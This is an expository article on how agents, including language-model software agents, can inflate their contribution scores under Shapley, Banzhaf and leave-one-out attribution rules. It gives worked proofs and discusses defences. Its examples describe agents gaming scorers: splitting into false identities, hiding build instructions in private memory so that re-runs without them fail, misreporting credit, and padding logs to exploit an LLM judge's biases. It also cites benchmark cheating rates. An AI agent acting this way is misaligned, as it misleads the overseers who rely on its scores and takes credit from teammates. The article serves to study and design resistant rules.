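# How agents can inflate their measured share of a team's result, and which scoring rules resist it

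## What a contribution score measures and how an agent can inflate it

An attribution rule turns a team's result into a number for each member, called the member's contribution score. People use these scores to decide who gets paid, who stays on the team and which behaviour to encourage. The members may be employees, companies that supply training data for a machine-learning model, or software agents, which are programs that run on large language models and plan, write code and check each other's work.

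Most of the scoring rules come from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups can achieve together and how their members might share it. The theory takes the members and their abilities as given and assigns each member a score. But Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, argue that sellers of training data have a reason to try to raise their scores once those scores determine money or access. The same is true of any agent that knows the rule. Such an agent can sometimes raise its score without changing the team's result.

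### A team of three agents

For example, three software agents build a small program. The Planner writes the specification, the Coder writes the program, and the Tester looks for faults and reports them back. An evaluator then runs 100 acceptance tests on the finished program. The team's result is the number of tests the program passes, in this case 90.

Most rules divide the 90 using the results that smaller teams would have obtained. The coalition value v(S) is the result that the group S would obtain without the others. An empty team obtains nothing, so v(∅) = 0.

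| Agents at work | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Planner | 0 |
| Coder | 36 |
| Tester | 0 |
| Planner and Coder | 54 |
| Planner and Tester | 0 |
| Coder and Tester | 36 |
| All three | 90 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is fairly ordinary. Nothing works without the Coder. The Tester checks the program against the Planner's specification, so it adds 36 tests when there is a specification and nothing otherwise.

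An agent's marginal contribution to a group is the change in coalition value when the agent joins. The Planner's marginal contribution is 18 when it joins the Coder (54 − 36) and 54 when it joins the Coder and the Tester (90 − 36). Scoring rules differ mainly in which marginal contributions they count and how much weight they give each.

Equal division counts none of them and gives each listed member the result divided by the number of members, here 90 / 3 = 30.

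An agent's leave-one-out score is the full team's result minus the team's result without that agent. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to such rules, calls it the counterfactual value. The Planner gets 90 − 36 = 54, the Coder 90 − 0 = 90 and the Tester 90 − 54 = 36. These scores add up to 180, twice the team's result, because many tests needed more than one agent and each of those agents gets full credit for them.

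A closely related score, the difference reward, is the team's result minus the result it would have had without an agent's action, or with a default action in its place. If the team passes 90 tests with the Planner's specification and would pass 60 with a stock one, the Planner's difference reward is 30.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages an agent's marginal contribution over all the orders in which the team could assemble. Three agents can arrive in six orders:

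| Order of arrival | Planner adds | Coder adds | Tester adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, Coder, Tester | 0 | 54 | 36 |
| Planner, Tester, Coder | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Coder, Planner, Tester | 18 | 36 | 36 |
| Coder, Tester, Planner | 54 | 36 | 0 |
| Tester, Planner, Coder | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Tester, Coder, Planner | 54 | 36 | 0 |
| Total | 126 | 342 | 72 |
| Total / 6 | 21 | 57 | 12 |

For a team of n agents the Shapley value of agent i is the sum, over every group S that does not contain i, of

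|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

The raw Banzhaf value averages the agent's marginal contribution over all 2^(n−1) groups that the other agents could form, weighting each group equally and disregarding the order in which agents join. For the Planner, the four groups are nobody, the Coder, the Tester, and both, which gives (0 + 18 + 0 + 54) / 4 = 18. The Coder gets (36 + 54 + 36 + 90) / 4 = 54 and the Tester gets (0 + 0 + 0 + 36) / 4 = 9. These scores total 81, so nine of the 90 tests are credited to no agent. The normalised Banzhaf value fixes this by dividing the full result in proportion to the raw scores. Multiplying each raw score by 90 / 81 gives the Planner 20, the Coder 60 and the Tester 10.

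| Rule | Planner | Coder | Tester | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Leave-one-out | 54 | 90 | 36 | 180 |
| Shapley | 21 | 57 | 12 | 90 |
| Raw Banzhaf | 18 | 54 | 9 | 81 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 20 | 60 | 10 | 90 |

The Tester's score runs from 9 to 36 with no change in anyone's behaviour.

The Shapley value and the raw Banzhaf value are both semivalues, which are weighted averages of an agent's marginal contributions in which the weight of a group depends only on its size. With three agents, the Shapley value puts a weight of 1/3 on joining nobody, 1/6 on joining each single colleague and 1/3 on joining both. The raw Banzhaf value puts 1/4 on each of these four cases. The Tester adds 36 when both colleagues are present and nothing otherwise, so it scores 12 under the Shapley value and 9 under the raw Banzhaf value. The leave-one-out score is the extreme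 case, with all the weight on joining all the other agents.

### Efficiency, symmetry and the null player

Game theorists compare rules by the properties they satisfy. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, state the standard ones formally:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to v(N), the full team's result. (The word has nothing to do with speed or waste.)
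- Symmetry: if swapping agent i for agent j never changes the value of a group that contains neither, i and j get the same score.
- Null player: if an agent's arrival never changes the value of any group, its score is zero.

Equal division satisfies efficiency and symmetry but fails the null-player test. If a Notetaker who makes no difference to any group's result joins the team, equal division gives the Notetaker 22.5 and cuts everyone else's score to the same amount. All the other rules in the table give the Notetaker zero and leave the other scores unchanged.

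The leave-one-out score and the raw Banzhaf value respect symmetry and the null player but lack efficiency. The same is true of other semivalues except the Shapley value, which is the only efficient one according to *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015). The normalised Banzhaf value has all three properties, but *Axiomatizations of the normalized Banzhaf value and the Shapley value* (van der Laan and van den Brink, 1998) points out that it loses some properties of the raw form through rescaling, including additivity. Additivity requires that the scores for two results added together equal the sum of the scores for each. Only the Shapley value combines additivity with the other three properties.

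If a scoring rule is efficient and the team's result stays fixed, an agent can inflate its score only by taking points from other agents, who may complain. Under leave-one-out scoring, which is not efficient, one agent's score can rise without anyone else's falling.

### Where the numbers come from

It is not obvious how to fill in the table of coalition values for a real team of language-model agents. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the scores depend on whether one removes an agent by deleting it or by keeping its role and putting a different model in it. In teams with an orchestrator, an agent that hands out the work, deletion concentrated the credit on a few indispensable roles, while swapping models spread it much more evenly. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes replaying the recorded run up to the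 absent agent's first turn, then replacing that agent with a baseline, such as silence, while the others continue.

Deletion also changes what every later agent reads. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, therefore replace a single message with alternatives and run the rest of the team to the end each time. The resulting credit is exact, apart from sampling error, if the log contains everything the later agents depend on. That guarantee no longer holds if they also depend on memory or outside conditions that the log doesn't record.

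Re-running the task with every possible team takes a lot of compute. Three agents make seven possible teams and ten agents make 1,023, and if the agents talk to each other, every team needs a fresh run. Many builders therefore use a language-model judge, a second model that reads the team's log and assigns the scores directly. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025), the judge receives the question, the final answer, each agent's output and the whole dialogue, and estimates each agent's contribution. *CANTANTE* (Zehle, 2026) uses a model to compare several runs of the same task and give each agent a credit between −1 and +1, and these credits need not add up to a fixed total.

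A judge's scores are not guaranteed to satisfy efficiency or symmetry, or to give a null player zero. They can also be wrong. Lu and colleagues asked judges to predict how a team would perform without some of its members, then removed those members and checked the result. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, the predictions were wrong in 30 to 52% of cases, mostly because the judge expected the reduced team to succeed and it failed. A judge that makes this error will tend to underrate the agents the team depended on. Using a more capable model as the judge did not reliably help.

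### Inflating a score and earning one

Suppose the Planner writes a better specification and the full team passes 96 tests, six more than before, with the rest of the table unchanged. The Planner's leave-one-out score rises from 54 to 60 and its Shapley value from 21 to 23. Both increases are fair because the team's result improved. Inflation is a rise in an agent's score that isn't explained by an improvement in the team's result.

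The usual measure of inflation is the manipulation gain, which is the total score of all the agent's identities after the manipulation divided by the score the agent would have received honestly. A gain of 1 means the manipulation had no effect, and a gain of 1.5 means it raised the score by half. Burnat and Davidson also use the difference between the two scores, which is safer when the honest score is close to zero. In one of the teams that Lu and colleagues studied, two agents had the same role, handling customer records and email, and the second added nothing once the first was there. Leave-one-out scoring gave most of that team's agents almost nothing, even though Shapley values showed that they contributed in smaller groups. If one of the two agents with the same role disabled the other, its own score could jump while the team's result stayed the same, and the ratio would be enormous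 or undefined.

The measure also requires an agreed definition of honest entry. For a data seller, that is one dataset under one name. The definition is less clear for software agents, because engineers have good reasons to run a coding agent as several sub-agents. The best option is probably to fix a convention, such as one name per operator, and measure against that.

### Three things an agent can change

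A contribution score depends on which agents are listed as team members, how well smaller groups of them would do, and what the scorer can observe. An agent may be able to tamper with each of these.

In identity splitting, an agent increases its share by registering as several players. For example, the Coder runs a front-end sub-agent and a back-end sub-agent, and registers them as two separate members in its own place. They do the same work the Coder did before, and the team still passes 90 tests. But equal division now splits the 90 four ways instead of three, so the Coder's two identities get 45 in total where it used to get 30, a manipulation gain of 1.5. In copying, a related trick, the agent enters the same work several times under different names.

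To do this, the Coder must control registration, and the scorer must be unable or unwilling to link the identities. Under equal division, the Coder only needs to know that each registered name gets a share. Splitting can also raise its share under rules that use marginal contributions, as Burnat and Davidson prove for the Shapley value, but there the Coder also needs some idea of how its parts depend on each other and on the rest of the team. They add that a similarity check can't detect a split from the content if the parts don't overlap, so the scorer needs other evidence, such as account records. An operator that creates every agent already has such evidence, but an open marketplace for agents may not.

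An agent can also raise its score by lowering the values of smaller groups. Over several earlier tasks, the Planner has moved the build instructions from the shared repository into its own private memory. It supplies them when the Coder needs them, so the full team still passes 90 tests. When the evaluator re-runs the task without the Planner, the Coder cannot build the program, either alone or with the Tester. Each of those groups used to pass 36 tests and now passes none. The Planner's leave-one-out score rises from 54 to 90, and its Shapley value rises from 21 to 39, a gain by a factor of about 1.86. The Coder's Shapley value drops from 57 to 39, although the Coder did nothing wrong.

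Yang and colleagues argue that sabotage does not benefit the saboteur under the Shapley value, because it lowers coalition values and so shrinks the total that the agents divide. They overlook damage that appears only when the saboteur is absent. Such damage does not reduce the total, which is still 90 in the example.

This trick works only if the Planner knows that the scorer compares the team with a version that lacks the Planner, and controls something that persists into that comparison. It fails if the re-run starts from a clean copy that the Planner never touched. It also fails under equal division, which doesn't use the results of smaller groups.

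An agent can sometimes get the same effect by misreporting who achieved what. In an example from Basteck and Huettner, three advertising channels (search, display and email) together produce a score of 54. The managers of search and email take 12 conversions that came from emails following up a search and report them as coming from email alone. If every other figure stays the same, the two channels' combined Shapley value rises by 2 and the total remains 54.

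Finally, what the scorer sees. The Tester used to repair small faults directly in the files, which left no trace in the log that the judge reads. Now it posts a separate message about each fault and lets the Coder make the repair. Every coalition value can stay as it was, and the log shows a much busier Tester. (If the logged work crowds out unlogged work that the team needed, the result suffers as well.)

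This takes the least power, because every agent controls its own messages. The Tester has to know which steps reach the judge and what the judge mistakes for a contribution. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes one weakness it could exploit, a trajectory-length bias, in which judges prefer the longer log whether or not the extra steps add value. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) deals with another, in which judges pass a failed run because the agent narrated it well. If automatic tests do the scoring, a polished log doesn't help, and an agent would have to exploit gaps in the tests instead.

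### Why scores attract manipulation

A score that nobody acts on is hardly worth inflating. Designers of agent teams, however, increasingly do act on them.

The incentive to inflate a contribution score is clearest when the score determines an agent's reward. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) redistributes rewards among self-interested language-model agents according to their Shapley values, to align each agent's interests more closely with the group's. But each agent then gains by raising its estimated Shapley value, so its interests match the group's only to the extent that the estimate is hard to inflate.

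Agents have an added incentive to inflate a score when it determines who is selected. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, studied agents that report how confident they are in their own work, where the most confident reports win a limited number of places. The agents inflated their reports. An agent just below the cut-off can win a place by exaggerating slightly, and because the standard penalty for inaccuracy grows only with the square of the exaggeration, it is too small to deter this. The same reasoning applies to a contribution score that decides who stays on the team.

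When scores affect how later work is routed, small advantages compound. Ebrahimi and colleagues give each agent a credibility, which sets its weight in the team's next answers. After each round they multiply it by 1 + η × (contribution score) × (team reward), where η is a learning rate. If η is 0.1, the team reward is 1 and two agents both start with a credibility of 0.5, an agent with a contribution score of 0.6 in every round reaches about 0.90 after ten rounds, while one with a score of 0.3 reaches about 0.67. Ebrahimi and colleagues hide the judge's scores from the agents "to prevent strategic gaming".

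During training, an agent can learn to inflate its score without intending to. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train a pair of models, a Thinker that reasons and a Solver that answers, and base the Thinker's reward on its leave-one-out score. The motive is sensible, since a shared reward would let one model be rewarded for the other's work. But training reinforces whatever raises the score, so if an awkward handover or a padded log happens to raise it, the model will produce more of them. The habit may also spread. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that models trained to exploit flawed rewards became more responsive to what they believed a grader wanted, even though the test material never mentioned the exploits they had learned.

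How readily current agents game an assessment depends heavily on the setting. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) planted opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of task and found overall cheating rates from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. *OWE-Bench* (2026), which gives agents long engineering tasks and keeps its checking code out of their reach, found exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. Most of the gap probably comes from the opportunities *CheatBench* planted. Both benchmarks test agents working alone, with no teammates to take credit from, so they are at best indirect evidence about attribution.

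An agent willing to inflate its score must also understand how its actions affect that score. In an experiment in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose among several reports, some honest and some distorted. When the expected payoff was printed next to each report, they almost always picked the one with the highest payoff, whether or not it was honest. When they had only a description of the audit policy and had to work out the payoffs themselves, they chose the honest report much less often, even where it had the highest expected payoff. Working out how a Shapley value responds to a missing set of build instructions looks like a similar but harder problem.

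## Proofs about splitting one agent into several identities

In a very small team, an agent can work out by hand what a split would do to its Shapley value. Suppose A and B together produce a result worth 1, and neither produces anything alone. Whoever arrives second completes the pair and gets all the credit. Each agent is second in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

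Now A splits its work between two identities, A1 and A2, and the result requires A1, A2 and B. Whichever of the three arrives last gets all the credit. Each arrives last in a third of the orders, so A's two identities together get 2/3 of the credit. Burnat and Davidson, who give this example, think such cases arise naturally in training data, because one seller may own both halves of a translation pair. A software agent is in the same position if it writes a front end and a back end that are useless without each other.

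A gets the same increase in the opposite case, where A and B are perfect substitutes. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) describes two sellers who offer identical data. Either seller's data is enough for the full result, so the first to arrive gets all the credit. Each seller comes first in half the orders and scores 1/2. If A enters its data a second time under another name, each of the three identical entries comes first in a third of the orders, and A's two entries together score 2/3.

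Copying is easier than splitting because A only has to enter the same thing twice, which takes almost no effort for data or software. A profits from a split only if its work divides into parts that have little value on their own.

### The general gain and the cost of an identity

Suppose the result requires all of n agents, so that each scores 1/n. One of them splits into k identities, and the result requires every one of those too. There are now n + k − 1 players with equal scores, and the splitter collects k/(n + k − 1). Dividing by its honest score of 1/n gives a manipulation gain of

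nk/(n + k − 1).

The formula also holds for n perfect substitutes when one of them enters k times.

| Agents in the team | 2 identities | 3 identities | 5 identities | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 2.14 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 10 |

With enough identities the splitter takes almost the whole result.

Each further identity adds less than the one before. Going from k to k + 1 identities adds (n − 1)/((n + k − 1)(n + k)) of the result, so if each extra identity has a fixed cost, the agent stops when the next one would add less than it costs. Say two agents share $100 and an extra identity costs $2. The second identity adds $16.67, the third $8.33 and the sixth $2.38. The seventh would add only $1.79, so the agent stops at six and keeps about $75.71 after costs, compared with $50 if it had used one identity.

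A fee that deters even the first split must exceed a third of an agent's honest score in a team of two, and 82% of that score in a team of ten.

These results all assume that only one agent splits. Aziz and Paterson (2009), in *False name manipulations in weighted voting games*, point out that every agent has the same motive to split, and that if all of them do, they return to parity. They will then have spent resources on the extra identities and gained nothing.

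In most teams, some of the value does not depend on every agent, so splitting gains less. Of the 90 tests passed by the Planner, Coder and Tester from the previous section, 36 require only the Coder, 18 require the Coder and the Planner, and 36 require all three. The Shapley value divides each batch equally among the agents it requires, so the Coder scores 36 + 9 + 12 = 57. If the Coder splits into two halves that are useless apart, together they score 36 + 12 + 18 = 66. This multiplies the Coder's score by 1.16, well below the 1.5 in the table for a team of three, because the Coder already had full credit for the first 36 tests.

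Copying itself would lower the Coder's total from 57 to 48. Only the first copy to arrive earns anything, and with two copies in the team, the first tends to arrive earlier than a single Coder would. But the Coder adds most when it arrives late, after the Planner and the Tester.

### Raw and normalised Banzhaf values

Burnat and Davidson extend the A and B example to every semivalue. When the result requires all the identities, an identity contributes something only if all the others are already present. Its score is therefore the weight that the rule puts on joining everyone else. If A has k identities, this weight is 1/(k + 1) under the Shapley value and 1/2^k under the raw Banzhaf value. Multiplying by k gives A's total:

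| A's identities | Shapley | Raw Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1/4 | 4/5 |

Under the raw Banzhaf value, A gains nothing from a second identity and loses from a third. But splitting in two also cuts B's score from 1/2 to 1/4. A1, A2 and B then all have the same raw score, so normalising gives each a third of the result, and A is back at 2/3. This is a serious weakness in practice, since paying out a fixed budget requires normalising. Even without normalising, B has a reason to complain if the scores decide a ranking.

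The raw value is neutral towards a second identity in any game, including games where A's parts are substitutes. Take any group S of the other agents. A1 can join S when A2 is absent or when A2 is present, and A2 can do likewise. Adding up these four marginal contributions gives

[v(S ∪ {A1}) − v(S)] + [v(S ∪ {A1, A2}) − v(S ∪ {A2})] + [v(S ∪ {A2}) − v(S)] + [v(S ∪ {A1, A2}) − v(S ∪ {A1})].

The values of the groups with only one of A's identities cancel, leaving 2 × [v(S ∪ {A1, A2}) − v(S)], which is twice what A contributed to S as a single agent. The split also doubles the number of groups in the average, so A's total stays the same. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) lists this property among the Banzhaf value's defining axioms, under the name 2-efficiency.

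There is no such guarantee for three identities. Suppose A splits into three parts, any two of which can do its whole job. A part makes a difference when B and exactly one of the other two parts are present, which happens in a quarter of the groups. Each part scores 1/4, so A's total rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The loss at three identities in the table therefore depends on the result requiring every part.

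The Coder's total under each rule shows how much depends on the type of manipulation:

| Rule | One identity | Two halves, both required | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Leave-one-out | 90 | 180 | 0 |
| Shapley | 57 | 66 | 48 |
| Raw Banzhaf | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 60 | 72 | 51.4 |

Leave-one-out scoring gives the most extreme results. Removing either half of the Coder stops the program, so each half gets credit for all 90 tests. Two copies of the Coder each get zero, because removing one changes nothing. Agarwal and colleagues reject leave-one-out scoring partly because two honest sellers with identical data would also get nothing.

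### What the impossibility theorem establishes

Burnat and Davidson turn the A and B example into a theorem about monotone games, in which an extra member never lowers the result. They prove that no attribution rule can meet two conditions in all such games:

- every reported identity gets exactly its Shapley value;
- no agent can raise its total by replacing one identity with several.

The conflict remains even if the result can only be 0 or 1.

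I would not read too much into this, one might say, because the first condition leaves only one candidate.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this condition. Burnat and Davidson prove that the Shapley value of reported identities does not always resist splitting, using the single example in which A's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Other rules might always resist it, and the Shapley value does in some teams. For example, if each agent adds a fixed amount regardless of who else is present, an agent's parts together score exactly what the agent would score without splitting.

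However, the example supports a stronger conclusion than the theorem. When the result requires A1, A2 and B, the three are interchangeable, so a symmetric rule scores them equally. If the rule is also efficient, it distributes the full result, so A gets 2/3 in total through A1 and A2. By the same reasoning, A gets 1/2 before the split. Every efficient rule that treats reported identities symmetrically therefore rewards this split, including equal division and the normalised Banzhaf value.

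Agarwal and colleagues prove a similar result for copying. If sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out the whole revenue and guarantee that copying never increases a seller's payment. For example, if one of the two sellers with identical data submits a copy, an anonymous rule must pay all three identical entries equally, so that seller gets 2/3 of the revenue.

A designer who wants to stop these manipulations has to pay out less than the full result, treat interchangeable identities differently, or find evidence of who owns which accounts. The entries themselves can't provide that evidence because, as Burnat and Davidson note, two identical accounts look the same whether one seller controls both or two sellers happen to hold the same data. They describe this as a limit on what the scorer can identify and don't claim that symmetry and resistance to copying are logically incompatible.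 A rule can pay one share for a set of identical accounts and divide it equally among them. That removes the profit from copying if one seller owns the whole set, but a seller who shares the set with a rival can still increase its portion by adding accounts.

### Copying when returns diminish

Han and colleagues study copying in submodular games, in which an agent's marginal contribution never grows as the group it joins gets larger. Several agents searching the same program for security flaws probably fit this description, since each additional searcher finds fewer new flaws. Han and colleagues also assume that a copy adds as much as the original to a group that has neither, and adds nothing to a group that already has one.

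Under these assumptions, copying never lowers an agent's total Shapley value. In their example, an agent in a team of three adds 3 on its own, 2 on average to a single colleague and 1 to both colleagues. Its honest Shapley value is the plain average, 2. Copying changes the weights on these three contributions:

| Copies added | Weight on 3 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 1 | Shapley total | Raw Banzhaf total |
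|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 3/5 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The weights are those of the Shapley value. With more copies, the first of them tends to arrive earlier, and in a submodular game earlier arrivals earn more credit. Adding the first copy increases the agent's total credit the most. Further copies raise the total towards v({i}), the result the agent could obtain alone, but never above it.

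Han and colleagues then give a test for whether a semivalue is robust to copying in all submodular games. The test sums the weight that the rule puts on the agent's contributions to groups of at most p colleagues, before and after copying. The rule is robust if and only if copying never raises this sum, for any p and any number of copies. This is because an agent in a submodular game contributes most, on average, to small groups, so copying can't raise the agent's total score unless it moves weight towards them. If copying does raise the sum for some p, one can construct a game in which the agent contributes only to groups of at most p colleagues and copying raises its total score.

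The Shapley value fails this test. The raw Banzhaf value passes because adding k copies multiplies all its weights by (k + 1)/2^k, which is 1 for one copy, 3/4 for two and 1/2 for three. Leave-one-out scoring also passes, since a single copy reduces the agent's total to zero. In general, rules that emphasise medium-sized and large groups resist copying better. The test covers only semivalues, so it doesn't apply to the normalised Banzhaf value, which still rewards the seller who copies identical data.

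Two runs of the same language model seldom produce identical work, so assuming exact copies is a simplification for software agents. Han and colleagues allow for small alterations. If each altered copy adds at most ε to the value of a group that already contains another copy, an agent with k + 1 identities gains at most (k + 1)ε more than it would from exact copies. When a second run finds real errors in the first, ε is no longer small, but the agent deserves part of the extra credit.

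The assumption of diminishing returns is a bigger restriction. It suits teams whose members do the same job, but teams with specialised roles often violate it, as the Coder's loss from copying shows. In those teams, the more serious threat is an agent splitting itself into parts that all have to be present.

### When splitting backfires

An agent can also lose much of its score by splitting. The clearest examples come from weighted voting games. Each player in these games has a weight, and a group succeeds if its combined weight reaches a quota. The players are often parties in a parliament, but Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2011) suggest in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* that the weights could also be the time, money or battery power that agents put into a task, with the quota as the amount the task requires. A player's Shapley value in such a game, which voting theorists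 call its Shapley–Shubik index, is the share of all possible joining orders in which the group reaches the quota when that player joins.

Take three players with a weight of 2 each, so that each has an index of 1/3. One of them splits into two identities with a weight of 1 each. What happens next depends on the quota:

| Quota | Honest share | Shapley–Shubik after the split | Normalised Banzhaf after the split |
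|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At quota 6, the group needs all four identities, so they have equal shares and the splitter holds two of them. At quota 5, the group needed all three players before the split, but afterward it needs only the other two players and one of the two small identities. A small identity brings the group to the quota only if it arrives third and the other small identity arrives last. This happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so each small identity's share is 1/12.

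More identities can make the loss worse. With two players of weight 5 and a quota of 6, each has an index of 1/2. If one of them splits in two, its total drops to 1/3, and if it splits into five identities of weight 1, its total drops to 1/6. (Aziz and colleagues give 2/3 for the split in two, but counting the six orders gives 1/3.)

The same split can lower a player's share under one index and raise it under the other. If one player has a weight of 2, four others have a weight of 1 each and the quota is 5, splitting the large player into two players of weight 1 cuts its combined Shapley–Shubik index from 2/5 to 1/3 but raises its combined normalised Banzhaf value from 5/17, or about 0.29, to 1/3.

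*Divide and Conquer* (Bachrach and Elkind, 2008) proves limits on how much an agent can gain or lose by splitting in two. In a game with n players, the split can multiply the agent's Shapley–Shubik index by at most 2n/(n + 1) and divide it by at most (n + 1)/2. The three-player example above reaches both limits, since splitting multiplies the index by 1.5 when the quota is 6 and halves it when the quota is 5.

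Counting orders gives the upper limit. Take any order of the other n − 1 players and any gap in it. If one of the two new identities reaches the quota from that gap, the unsplit player would have reached it too. There are at most 2n ways to place the pair with at least one identity in the gap: two with both there, and n − 1 for each identity with the other in a different gap. The number of orders grows from n! to (n + 1)!, so the index can grow by a factor of at most 2n × n!/(n + 1)! = 2n/(n + 1). This is the earlier formula with k = 2, so no weighted voting game allows a larger proportional gain from splitting in two than a game that requires every player.

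Aziz and Paterson prove that splitting in two can at most double a player's normalised Banzhaf value. Splitting can also reduce it severely. In one example from a family described by Aziz and colleagues, the quota is 150 and there are 100 players, one with a weight of 200 and 99 with a weight of 1. The large player starts with complete control, but after splitting into two identities of weight 100, it keeps only about a fifth of the total.

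In *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021) allow many large players to split at once, into any number of identities. Small players have one vote each and cannot split. The large players' joint Shapley–Shubik index is at most twice their share of the votes, no matter how they divide those votes, but the Banzhaf index has no such limit.

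This bound compares power with votes, so a player can still gain far more than a factor of two over its honest index. Suppose one player has 91 votes, nine have one vote each and the quota is 100. All ten players are needed to reach the quota, so the large player's honest index is 1/10. If it splits into 91 identities with one vote each, its total index is 0.91, a gain of a factor of 9.1. The bound also rules nothing out once the large players hold half of the votes, since no index can exceed 1.

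### Does computational hardness protect a rule?

Some splits raise a player's measured share and others lower it, so the player has to work out which ones help. Bachrach and Elkind prove that deciding whether a helpful split exists is NP-hard for the Shapley–Shubik index, and Aziz and Paterson prove the same for the normalised Banzhaf value. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and no known algorithm solves such problems quickly in all cases. Both results hold even if the player may only split into two equal parts.

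The problem is probably harder than that. Gafni and colleagues report that Rey and Rothe (2014) found it PP-complete for two equal parts under the Shapley–Shubik index and for three equal parts under the Banzhaf index, and PP-hard under both indices when the player can split in any way. PP-complete problems are the hardest in PP, a class that contains NP and includes questions such as whether most of a huge number of groups would succeed.

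Aziz and Paterson argue that this complexity "acts as a barrier" to manipulation, but a hardness proof shows only that some games are difficult, and the games in these proofs are peculiar. Bachrach and Elkind start from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. They multiply the numbers by eight to get the other players' weights, add a player of weight 1, and give the manipulator a weight of 2. They set the quota so that the manipulator has power exactly when the list divides evenly. If it does, splitting into two players of weight 1 raises the manipulator's index. If it doesn't, the index is zero with or without the split. The manipulator in these games can therefore split without solving the partition problem and never be worse off.

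Other games are easier to analyse. If the weights are small whole numbers and the player can use only a few identities, it can try every split and calculate each index exactly in reasonable time. If the other players' weights are large, it can estimate the indices from a random sample of orders. No search is needed when the quota is so high that every player must take part, because splitting into identities that must all take part as well always benefits the player.

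Aziz and colleagues tested how often a simple search succeeds. They generated random games with 5 to 24 players, drew the weights from a normal distribution with a mean of 200, and chose the quota at random between zero and the total weight. They then tried every way of splitting a player into two with whole-number weights and estimated the index each time. They found at least one profitable split in over 95.5% of the games under the Shapley–Shubik index and in over 92.5% under the normalised Banzhaf value. They conclude that such attacks are a real problem despite the hardness results. This is a change of view for Aziz and Paterson, who both worked on the study.

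The experiment counted any increase of more than 0.002 in the index as profitable, so many of the gains could have been tiny. Most splits were harmful, and in every setting fewer than 40% of all splits raised the Shapley–Shubik index. A player that splits at random will usually lose, which gives a rule some protection against manipulators who can't estimate their scores.

Computational hardness offers even less protection in small teams. With ten agents, a laptop can calculate every score instantly once it has the coalition values. The scorer also has to calculate or estimate the scores, so a problem too large for the manipulator may be too large for the scorer. Aziz and colleagues reply that the scorer may have much more computing power. That is plausible when a large platform faces individual users, but less so when the manipulator is a capable software agent.

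For a team of language-model agents, the greater obstacle is likely to be a lack of information. To predict the effect of a split, an agent needs to know how groups containing only some of its parts would perform, and finding this out may require another run of the task for each group. An agent that works on many similar tasks could avoid the calculation by registering a second identity for a while and comparing its total score with and without the split. It would need enough tasks to distinguish the difference from noise. In the example of A and B, the difference is a third of the agent's honest score.

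## Proofs about rules designed to withstand splits and copies

Any rule that distributes the full result and treats interchangeable identities alike will reward some splits, as the example of A and B showed. Designers have therefore tried scoring something other than identities, giving less credit to work that resembles other work, and grouping identities before scoring them. Each approach has a proof that it works under certain conditions, but each also disadvantages honest agents in some way.

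### Scoring skills instead of identities

*Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) describes each agent by its skills, which can be abilities or resources. Every skill is unique and belongs to one agent. The scorer knows the list T of all skills that any agent might have, and the result v(S) that each set of skills S would obtain. An agent can hide some of its skills, divide them among false names, or join other agents under a single name. It can't claim a skill it lacks, because the lie would come out as soon as the team needed that skill.

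A simple defence is to treat each skill as a player, calculate its Shapley value, and credit each identity with the total for the skills it declares. Splitting or merging identities doesn't change the skills, so it doesn't change the total credit for them. If the result requires skills a, b and c, each scores 1/3, and an agent that holds b and c gets 2/3 whether it uses one name or two.

This removes the gain from splitting by giving the honest agent the share it would have received by splitting. The agent that holds only *a* gets 1/3 instead of 1/2, even though neither agent can do anything without the other.

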